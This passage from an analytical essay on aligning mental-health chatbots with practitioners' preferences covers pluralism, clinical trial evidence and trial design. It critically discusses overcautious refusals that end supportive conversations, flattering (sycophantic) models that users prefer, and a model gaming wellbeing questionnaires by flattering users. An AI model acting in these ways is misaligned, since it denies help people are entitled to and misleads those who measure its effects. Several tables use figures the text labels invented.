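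If practitioners declare their outlooks, the labels for the sister case might be "A, engagement first" and "B, safety first". A reward model could take the outlook as an extra input and learn a separate ranking for each. This would extend jury learning, which Jafari and colleagues cite as a way to implement their proposal, from demographic groups to schools of practice. But Gordon and colleagues found that individual differences mattered more than groups, and the same could be true of outlooks. Recording the outlook is of little use if it barely improves the model's predictions of a practitioner's choices.

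Declaring an outlook might also change the ratings. A psychiatrist who has just written "safety first" on a form may feel obliged to rate accordingly, even for a family quarrel she would normally treat more lightly. A developer could ask half the practitioners to declare their outlook before rating and the other half afterwards. If ratings differ more between outlooks in the first group, declaring an outlook first has created some of the disagreement the form was meant to record.

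With the invented figures used so far, the methods would give the woman different replies:

| Method | What the developer stores | What the model learns | What the woman gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft label | 60% preferred A | A small lead for A | The message, about 58 times in 59 |
| Scores with a spread | Ten scores for each response | Practitioners are divided about A but not B | The question, if the developer penalises spread |
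| Jury | Each practitioner's own scores | How each would score a new response | The message with four safety-first jurors, the question with five |
| Separate goals | One choice for empathy, one for safety | Two scores for each response | The question at equal weights, the message if empathy counts three times as much |
| Declared outlooks | Each choice with its outlook | One ranking per outlook | Depends on who selects the outlook |

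Practitioners supply everything in the second column, but what the woman gets depends as much on settings the developer chooses: β, a penalty, a seat on a jury and a weight.

### Caution where experts differ

Caution seems sensible where experts disagree. For example, if three psychiatrists can't agree whether a response to a suicidal person is good, a model should perhaps hold back or pass the conversation to a human.

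The UCLA study cites OpenAI's estimate that about a million people a week discuss suicidal plans or intentions with ChatGPT. If each had one such conversation a week and a human reviewer spent five minutes on it, OpenAI would need more than 2,000 full-time reviewers for this topic alone. A rich company could afford that, but the reviewers would presumably disagree as much as the psychiatrists did, and someone in crisis would have to wait for an answer.

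Holding back does less harm, but it can still hurt people. Jafari and colleagues write that a refusal can feel invalidating and, in a crisis, may fail to give the person resources they need. People who can't afford a therapist may suffer most when a model ends a supportive conversation out of caution. Experts in the study also disagreed a lot about suicide and psychosis, so a model that followed their disagreement would hold back on topics where people may need help most.

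The rule isn't neutral between the psychiatrists either. The engagement-first psychiatrist considers the guarded response the risky one, so a developer who responds to the dispute by making the model more guarded has settled it in favour of the other two.

The proposal can still work if caution means avoiding steps that are hard to reverse. In the sister case, Response B and the draft that comes with advice to wait a day are both cautious in this sense, and neither leaves the woman without help. Response D, which declines to write the message and suggests a counsellor, mainly protects the company. A model could give a suicidal user the number of a crisis line and keep talking. Practitioners who disagree about the ideal response might well agree that ending the conversation is worse.

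### Choosing an outlook for the setting

The developer of a chatbot for a crisis hotline knows roughly why people will contact it, so they can give more weight to practitioners whose outlook suits a crisis. Jafari and colleagues admit that this doesn't work for a general chatbot, because its developer can't know whether the next user will be idly curious about coping strategies or in danger. They suggest that the model might switch outlook based on signs it detects in the conversation, and call this an open problem.

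Some arithmetic shows why it is hard. Suppose one conversation in 100 involves a crisis, and the software detects 90% of crises but also wrongly flags 5% of other conversations. Out of 10,000 conversations, it would flag 90 real crises and 495 false ones. About 85% of the people given the safety-first treatment would not be in crisis, and ten people in crisis would get the everyday treatment. The false alarms hardly matter if the safety-first treatment is one kind question, but a refusal would deny help to 495 people who are not in crisis.

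A clinic that buys a model meant to have a particular outlook also needs to check that it does. *Whose Alignment?* (2026) examined models meant to follow different organisations' policies. In one domain, models that differed greatly in how well they followed the intended reasoning gave similarly accurate answers, so correct answers alone didn't show which values a model was applying. The most informative test cases would be those like the sister's, where practitioners with different outlooks would recommend different responses.

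### Three ways to voice a disagreement

A model can also express the disagreement to the user. Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three ways of doing so:

- Overton pluralism means presenting all the reasonable answers, either as a set or combined in one response. The name comes from the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.
- Steerable pluralism means faithfully following a particular perspective when someone specifies it.
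- Distributional pluralism means giving each answer as often as a chosen population would give it.

The last of these would give the woman the message 60% of the time and the question 40% of the time. Sorensen and colleagues recommend it for purposes such as simulating survey respondents, where the model should reproduce the spread of answers. If it were used to give advice, two women with the same request could get different help by chance, and if one practitioner in twenty recommended something harmful, the model would recommend it about one time in twenty. Sorensen and colleagues also tested several models from 2023 and 2024 and found that those trained to be helpful mostly matched the spread of human opinion less well than the original versions did. On questions put to Americans, the distance between people's answers and those of Llama 2's 13-billion-parameter model rose from 0.37 to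 0.53 after this training, where 0 means identical. That makes the model worse at simulating survey respondents, but for someone who wants advice, it matters more whether the narrower range contains the right answers.

Steering lets the user supply what practitioners had to guess. The woman could say that family duty matters to her as a Muslim, or that she has thought about this for years and only wants help with the wording. According to *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), developers can now adapt models to a person or group with very little context, for instance with personalised reward models. The danger is that users will steer the model towards flattery, since wanting a model that always takes your side is also a preference. In the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, the majority chose the sycophantic version. A developer can reduce this risk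 by letting users set their values and circumstances but not whether the model agrees with them. Even then, the model could stereotype the woman by assuming that all Muslim women have the same view of family duty, a risk that Sorensen and colleagues also raise.

Presenting several views gives the woman the most accurate picture of what the ten practitioners think. The model could draft the message and add that some people would send it now, while others would wait a day in case they regret it. It would need a rule for which views are reasonable, or it might present a sound view and a silly one as equals. The practitioners' split votes could help with that rule, since a view that four in ten hold probably belongs in the answer, while one that a single practitioner holds may not.

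Recent work has made it easier to train a model to present several views. Modular Pluralism, an earlier system, needed separate models for different communities and another to merge their answers. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) trains one small model to present the views directly. Ordinary training may already produce some of this, since longer answers tend to mention more than one perspective. But people prefer assertive answers, as Sorensen and colleagues note, so a model trained on what users like may learn to stop mentioning the alternatives.

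### When options are a burden

Sorensen and colleagues favour presenting several views when giving advice, partly because it encourages people to deliberate. Deliberation takes time and a fairly clear head, and a person in distress may have neither. Suppose someone writes during a panic attack that she can't breathe. If the model replies that some therapists recommend slow breathing while others prefer to let the panic pass without fighting it, she has to choose between them when she is least able to. Either suggestion alone would probably help her more than a comparison of the two.

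Offering several options can also burden people when a wrong choice is dangerous. Suppose a man with a plan to kill himself asks whether he should tell his wife. Practitioners may differ over how to raise it with her, but giving him a balanced account of the arguments for silence could lead to his death. The model should help him reach someone tonight. Options can also burden people who are in no danger. A woman who hasn't slept since her mother's funeral and asks what to write on a card wants one sentence she can use.

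The woman in the sister case can probably weigh two possibilities. She has made a decision, nobody is in immediate danger, and the alternative to sending the message now takes one sentence to explain. If she had written at three in the morning, straight after the quarrel, a single suggestion to save the draft until breakfast might have helped her more. This is a guess about what distressed people can use. A developer could test it by giving some users one suggestion and others three, then asking them a week later what they did.

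## Whether practitioners' preferences predict people's later wellbeing

A developer who trains on practitioners' preferences needs to know whether people who get the kind of response practitioners prefer are better off some months later than people who get the kind they rank lower. The case for asking practitioners depends on this being true. Asking users a week later what they did would be a start, but it would not show whether they were better off months later.

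Psychologists would call practitioners' preferences valid if they predicted people's later wellbeing. Practitioners can agree with one another without their preferences being valid. Suppose researchers somehow knew which response in each of 100 pairs did people more good. If practitioners were unanimous about every pair but picked the better response in only 50, their preferences would predict wellbeing no better than chance.

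Poor agreement limits validity if raters' scores differ only because of error. In that case, the correlation between one rater's scores and any outcome can't exceed the square root of the ICC. That limit is √0.269, or 0.52, for one of Jafari and colleagues' psychiatrists, and √0.525, or 0.72, for the average of all three. The real limits are probably somewhat higher, because these ICCs also count differences in strictness, which don't affect correlations. But raters may differ because some know more than others. If one psychiatrist understood suicidal patients better than the other two, the correlation between her scores and an outcome could exceed the limit, and averaging would dilute the best information in the dataset.

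### Ratings of therapists and their clients' results

Therapy researchers have long asked a similar question: whether trained observers' ratings of therapists predict how clients fare. The observers rate adherence, which is how accurately a therapist carries out the elements of a treatment, and competence, which is how skilfully she does so. They have more information than someone who reads a single reply, but their ratings predict client outcomes poorly. *The D*Phase-study*, a trial protocol, cites a meta-analysis across many disorders in which neither adherence nor competence generally had a significant effect, although competence had a modest one in depression. Collyer, Eisler and Woolgar (2019) combined the available studies of therapy with children and adolescents in *Systematic literature review and meta-analysis*. The effect of adherence was 0.096, which accounts for less than 1% of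 the variation in outcomes, according to *Allegiance and Treatment Quality as Moderators of the Comparative Effectiveness of Psychotherapy*.

*Quality of cognitive-behavioural therapy in routine psychiatric care* reports a similar result from ordinary clinics. In Stockholm, 29 therapists role-played therapy with a standardised patient, and 76% of them passed the threshold for competence. Their 85 real patients improved a great deal, but the amount of improvement was not associated with the therapists' competence or adherence. A study of that size has only an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.3, so it could easily have missed a weaker one.

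These studies may underestimate how well observers can judge therapy. If most therapists in a study are competent, differences in competence can't explain much of the variation in outcomes. A good therapist may also depart from the manual when a client is struggling, so low adherence would be more common in hard cases. The relationship between competence and outcomes may also be nonlinear. *The influence of therapy quality on outcomes from behavioural activation* describes a study by Branson and colleagues that found no linear effect of competence, although the most competent tenth of therapists had the best results and the least competent tenth the worst. If ratings of chatbots work the same way, practitioners could reliably reject terrible responses and still be unable to rank decent ones.

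The working alliance, roughly how much the client and therapist agree on goals and trust each other, predicts outcomes better. Flückiger and colleagues' 2018 meta-analysis covered 295 studies and more than 30,000 therapies. *Psychotherapy Works* gives the correlation between alliance and outcome as 0.278 (95% confidence interval 0.256 to 0.299), so alliance accounts for about 8% of the variation in outcomes. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 59% of clients with an above-average alliance will have an above-average outcome. With a correlation of 0.1, the figure would be 53%.

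It is less clear whose rating of the alliance best predicts improvement. *Improving treatment outcomes for adolescents with borderline personality disorder* reports that the association between alliance and outcome holds whoever does the rating. But *Therapeutic Alliance in Technology-Based Interventions for the Treatment of Depression* describes a study by Berger and colleagues in which patients' ratings after 12 weeks predicted the change in their depression in both treatment groups, but therapists' ratings did in only one. Patients who are already recovering may rate the relationship more highly, but this can't fully explain the association, because in another study from the same review, patients' ratings of an internet programme still predicted improvement after the researchers allowed for early changes in symptoms.

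Users' ratings aren't a simple replacement for practitioners' ratings, because a chatbot can earn by flattery the same rating that a client gives a therapist who sometimes disagrees with her. In the three-week trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, users of the sycophantic model felt better understood by it over time, but no better understood by other people. The therapy studies suggest that developers shouldn't give much weight to how well a rater knows a treatment manual, and that they should trust practitioners' votes more when they reject a response as dangerous than when they prefer one sensible response to another. Developers could also ask users, some weeks into using a model, whether it is helping them with what they came for.

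### Chatbots compared with nothing

Most trials of chatbots compare people who use one with people who don't. Heinz and colleagues, for example, tested Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Dartmouth College. VTDigger's *Can a chatbot be a responsible therapist?* (2026) calls it the first generative AI chatbot for mental health to show clinical results in a published trial. According to *The Digital Mirror*, the 210 participants had depression, anxiety or a raised risk of eating disorders, and treatment lasted a month. *Artificial intelligence (AI) chatbot reduced depression, anxiety, and eating disorder risk symptoms* (Xi, 2026) reports that users' symptoms fell more than those of people on a waiting list.

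In a larger trial published in 2026, Shoshani and colleagues assigned 995 distressed Israeli students to a chatbot called Kai, weekly group therapy with a psychologist, or a waiting list for three months. Vidal's *Bénéfices d'une IA conversationnelle sur les symptômes anxieux et le bienêtre d'étudiants* gives the results. Kai users' anxiety fell from 7.27 to 6.28 on a 21-point scale and was 6.16 three months later. At the end of treatment, their anxiety was 2.17 points lower than the therapy group's and 2.15 points lower than the waiting list's. More than half of that difference came from increased anxiety in the other two groups. Kai users' advantage in depression was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for other factors.

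Other results are weaker. In *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026), the Flourish app made users slightly calmer, by about 0.04 standard deviations. *AI health chatbot shows no benefit for perinatal anxiety or depression* (Shroff, 2026) reports a null result for women around the time of childbirth. *The effectiveness of AI-based cognitive behavioral therapy chatbots for anxiety and depression* combined several trials and found an effect of -0.40 on depression (negative means fewer symptoms) but a non-significant -0.03 on anxiety. *AI Safety Training Can be Clinically Harmful* (2026) cites an earlier meta-analysis of 18 trials that found small short-term effects on both depression and anxiety, and no substantial effect at three months.

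To find out which of two chatbot replies is better, researchers have to give people different chatbots, because a comparison with a waiting list can only show that a chatbot is better than waiting.

### Chatbots compared with one another

*Effectiveness of a Fully Automated Mobile Therapeutic Versus a General Chatbot* (Kuta, Novak and colleagues, 2026) compared a chatbot designed around solution-focused therapy with ordinary ChatGPT and with no chatbot. After three weeks, both chatbot groups had lower depression scores than the group with no chatbot, by 0.47 and 0.44 standard deviations, and the two chatbots did not differ significantly on any measure. The trial was a pilot with 44 people in one chatbot group and 60 in the other, so it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.56 standard deviations between the chatbots and little chance of detecting a small one. Only 39% of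 the therapy chatbot's users finished all their sessions, compared with 62% of ChatGPT's users.

The UK AI Security Institute ran a much larger test of ordinary advice. In *People readily follow personal advice from AI*, Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues (2025) had 2,302 people talk to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most talked about their health, career or relationships, and the rest talked about hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of the advice groups said they had followed the advice. The advice groups' wellbeing had dipped slightly compared with the hobby group's straight after the conversation, but there was no difference by the follow-up. Half the advice groups had a version with instructions inspired by cognitive behavioural therapy and goal-setting, which made no difference to wellbeing either.

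That last result gives some reason to doubt that practitioners' knowledge will make a model more helpful, but it comes from one short conversation and from changing the model's instructions, not its training. Licensed professionals in the trial graded sample replies for harm, and the researchers trained a small model on those grades to block harmful replies. Because they used it in every group, the trial can't show whether blocking those replies made anyone better off.

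Two longer trials varied the chatbot's manner. OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes one by the MIT Media Lab, in which nearly 1,000 people used ChatGPT for four weeks through text, a neutral voice, or a more engaging voice. The engaging voice did not lead to worse outcomes than text or the neutral voice. People who used ChatGPT longer each day had worse outcomes, but participants chose how long to talk, and those who were already unhappy may have talked more.

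The other study is the closest in design to what a developer would need. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) altered the internal activity of Meta's Llama 3.1 to produce five versions, ranging from cold and formal to very warm and personal. They assigned 2,028 British adults to one version each, for five to ten minutes every weekday over four weeks. In the first session, people rated the warmer versions 11 points more engaging on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, but users of the warmer versions were sadder when conversations ended. After the month, warmth had no detectable effect on emotional health, and the 95% confidence interval was narrow, from -0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations.

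A developer who chose a model based on users' first-day preferences would have picked a warmer one, with no measurable benefit to users' emotional health. This strengthens the case against relying on what users like in the moment. But no practitioners judged the five versions, so the trial can't show whether they would have chosen better.

### The closest link between ratings and recovery

None of these trials compared models trained on different people's preferences. *Multi-Objective Alignment of Language Models for Personalized Psychotherapy* describes models trained for different goals, but the researchers only collected ratings of the models' replies and didn't follow any users.

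The British company Limbic has come nearest to linking clinicians' ratings with users' recovery. In *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions*, Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues (2026) tested software that guides a general-purpose model through cognitive behavioural therapy. Clinicians who didn't know the source of each transcript preferred the guided models to unguided ones 82.7% of the time, according to Limbic's *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy*. They scored 74.3% of the AI sessions higher than the top tenth of human therapists' sessions, but users rated the AI and the human therapists about equally.

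The company also analysed records from nearly 9,000 users of its live service. Of those with the most exposure to the guiding software, 51.7% recovered, compared with 32.8% of those with less. Nobody assigned users to high or low exposure, so the software may not have caused the gap. People who are getting better may simply be more likely to keep using the service. If 42% of users recover regardless of the software, and 61% of those who recover have high exposure compared with 42% of those who don't, the recovery rates in the two groups will be about 51% and 33%. Limbic sells the software, so an independent trial with random assignment would provide much stronger evidence than this comparison.

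### Could outcomes settle the disagreement?

The counsellor in the earlier example expected a question to prevent 20 regretted messages in 100, the psychologist expected 5, and both would choose the question if the number were above 10. A developer could give each response to a few thousand users with similar requests and ask them a year later. The results might look like these, which are invented:

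| A year later | Model wrote the message | Model asked what happened |
|---|---|---|
| Regret sending a message | 18% | 9% |
| Average anxiety, from 0 to 21 | 5.1 | 5.9 |
| In touch with the sibling | 22% | 41% |
| Feel that the decision was their own | 91% | 78% |
| Average life satisfaction, from 0 to 10 | 6.8 | 6.8 |

The question prevented 9 regretted messages in 100, so the counsellor should now agree with the psychologist and choose A. More ratings would not have resolved their disagreement.

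In the other rows, the message does better on anxiety and the question does better on family ties, which again raises the dispute about what wellbeing is. Figures like these can't settle that dispute, but practitioners can use them to see what they give up with each choice, which they would otherwise have to guess.

Soh and colleagues ran a trial in which people reflected on their careers either by talking to a GPT-4o agent or by writing alone in an online journal. *Faithful Where It Can Be Checked* (2026) reports that those who talked to the agent ended up less committed to their career plans. This may have helped people who gave up an unsuitable plan and probably hurt people who began to doubt a good one, but a questionnaire about commitment can't distinguish the two groups.

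Outcomes may conflict less often than the invented table suggests. In Kirk and colleagues' data, depression, anxiety and general wellbeing were so closely related that the researchers combined them into one score, and they combined loneliness and social connection into another for the same reason. If one model's users did better on both scores and felt just as free to decide for themselves, most theories of wellbeing would favour that model, and the developer would not need to choose between those theories.

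### Training directly on outcomes

One problem with rewarding a model directly for users' later wellbeing, instead of using practitioners' preferences, is that wellbeing outcomes contain very little information about any particular reply. Suppose that one model makes people better off than another by a tenth of a standard deviation. A randomly chosen user of the better model will then be doing better than a randomly chosen user of the worse one only 53% of the time. Each user may also have read several hundred replies by then, and her wellbeing score can't be used to tell which of them helped.

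The results also arrive late. A developer who waits six months for them will learn about a model that it may already have replaced.

A model can look better than it is when users drop out, just as a counsellor can when clients leave. If 20 in 100 users get worse and half of those 20 ignore the final questionnaire, only 10 of the 90 people who answer, or 11%, will be worse off. Researchers therefore have to follow up everyone they assigned, including people who stopped using the model.

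Rare harms are even easier to miss. If a model seriously harms one user in 1,000, a group of 1,570 people has about a 21% chance of containing no such case. Researchers would need about 23,500 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between a model that harms two users in 1,000 and one that harms one in 1,000. A product with hundreds of millions of users could harm many people before any trial of ordinary size detected the problem.

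Training on a questionnaire score is also risky because the model will learn whatever raises the score. The usual depression questionnaire asks how often symptoms have bothered someone over the past two weeks. A model could raise scores by helping people sleep and see their friends, but also by flattering them more in the two weeks before the questionnaire or persuading them that their bad days don't count. Kirk and colleagues found that warmer versions improved people's mood immediately after a conversation but did not improve their emotional health over the month, so a developer who rewarded same-day mood would have trained the model for the wrong outcome. It is safer to train on practitioners' preferences and use outcomes as a test, including some measures not used in training.

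### The missing experiment

A developer could test practitioners' preferences directly:

1. Recruit practitioners with opposed clinical outlooks, such as safety first and engagement first, and have both groups judge the same pairs.
2. Train two copies of one model, each on one group's choices, and a third copy on ordinary users' choices.
3. Ask a new panel of practitioners which model's replies they prefer, without telling them which is which.
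4. Assign adult volunteers to the three models at random for six months.
5. Measure symptoms, life satisfaction, relationships and independence at the start, at the end and some months later.

The trial needs the third model because comparing only the first two could show which outlook serves people better, but not whether practitioners of either outlook do worse than the users themselves.

The number of people required in each group is

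n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d²

where d is the difference between two models in standard deviations, 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

| Difference to detect | People per group | If 30% drop out |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 390 | 560 |
| 0.1 | 1,570 | 2,240 |
| 0.05 | 6,280 | 8,970 |

The difference would probably be smaller than 0.2. Flattery had an effect of that size on social satisfaction in the trial by Ibrahim and colleagues, and two models trained by sensible practitioners would differ less than a flattering model and a neutral one. Testing several outcomes also requires more people. For *Tailored to you*, Google DeepMind's researchers planned 380 people per group to detect a difference of 0.3 with at least 90% power, whereas a simple calculation for one outcome gives about 230.

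A big company could afford even the largest version. Paying three groups of 8,970 people $20 per person for an hour of questionnaires would cost about $540,000. Participants would otherwise use the chatbot as they normally do.

One such trial could still mislead, because guessing would be right half the time. If the panel in step 3 preferred the safety-first model and that model's users did better, the panel might have been lucky. Researchers would need many comparisons to estimate how well practitioners' preferences predict wellbeing. They could vary several features of the replies at once, as Luettgau and colleagues did, and ask the panel to predict which version of each feature would help. If the panel predicted 15 of 20 correctly, luck would be an unlikely explanation, because guessing does that well only about 2% of the time. The trial would need enough users to establish which version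 of each feature helped, which could be difficult if most features have little effect.

### People in crisis

Doctors generally consider random assignment ethical when experts are uncertain which treatment is better. The six-to-four split over the sister case is a good reason to run a trial on such requests. This justification would not apply if one model were likely to ignore a suicidal user, since no reasonable panel is divided about that. All the models in the experiment would need the same minimum protections, such as recognising a suicide plan and helping the person to reach someone.

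Most researchers avoid the problem by excluding people at risk. Shoshani and colleagues left out students with suicidal thoughts, and Kuta and colleagues left out anyone in psychiatric treatment. These exclusions are understandable, but the results provide no evidence about the users for whom developers most want clinicians' advice. The exclusions also don't remove the risk, because some participants will reach a crisis during a six-month trial.

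Human review can help. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, conversations with 8% of participants set off a safety alert. Staff reviewed every alert within two hours, and none met the criteria for contacting the participant. At that rate, the largest trial above would leave staff with more than 2,000 people's conversations to review. It also helps to run a small pilot first. Google DeepMind's researchers tested their model with 119 people for two days, noticed that it sometimes escalated the emotional content of a conversation, and changed its instructions before the main trial.

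Trials that involve human therapists can include people at higher risk. HealthDay's *Therapist-Led Online Cognitive Behavioral Therapy Aids Depression* (2026) describes one in which 334 depressed adults received either therapy by instant message or their usual care. After six months, the therapy group's depression scores were 0.43 standard deviations lower. That group also had 12 serious adverse events, compared with 2 in the usual-care group. The researchers judged that none was definitely or probably related to the therapy, which they could do only because they had counted and investigated the events. A developer that tests chatbots on people in distress should also count and investigate serious adverse events, and decide beforehand how many would stop the trial.
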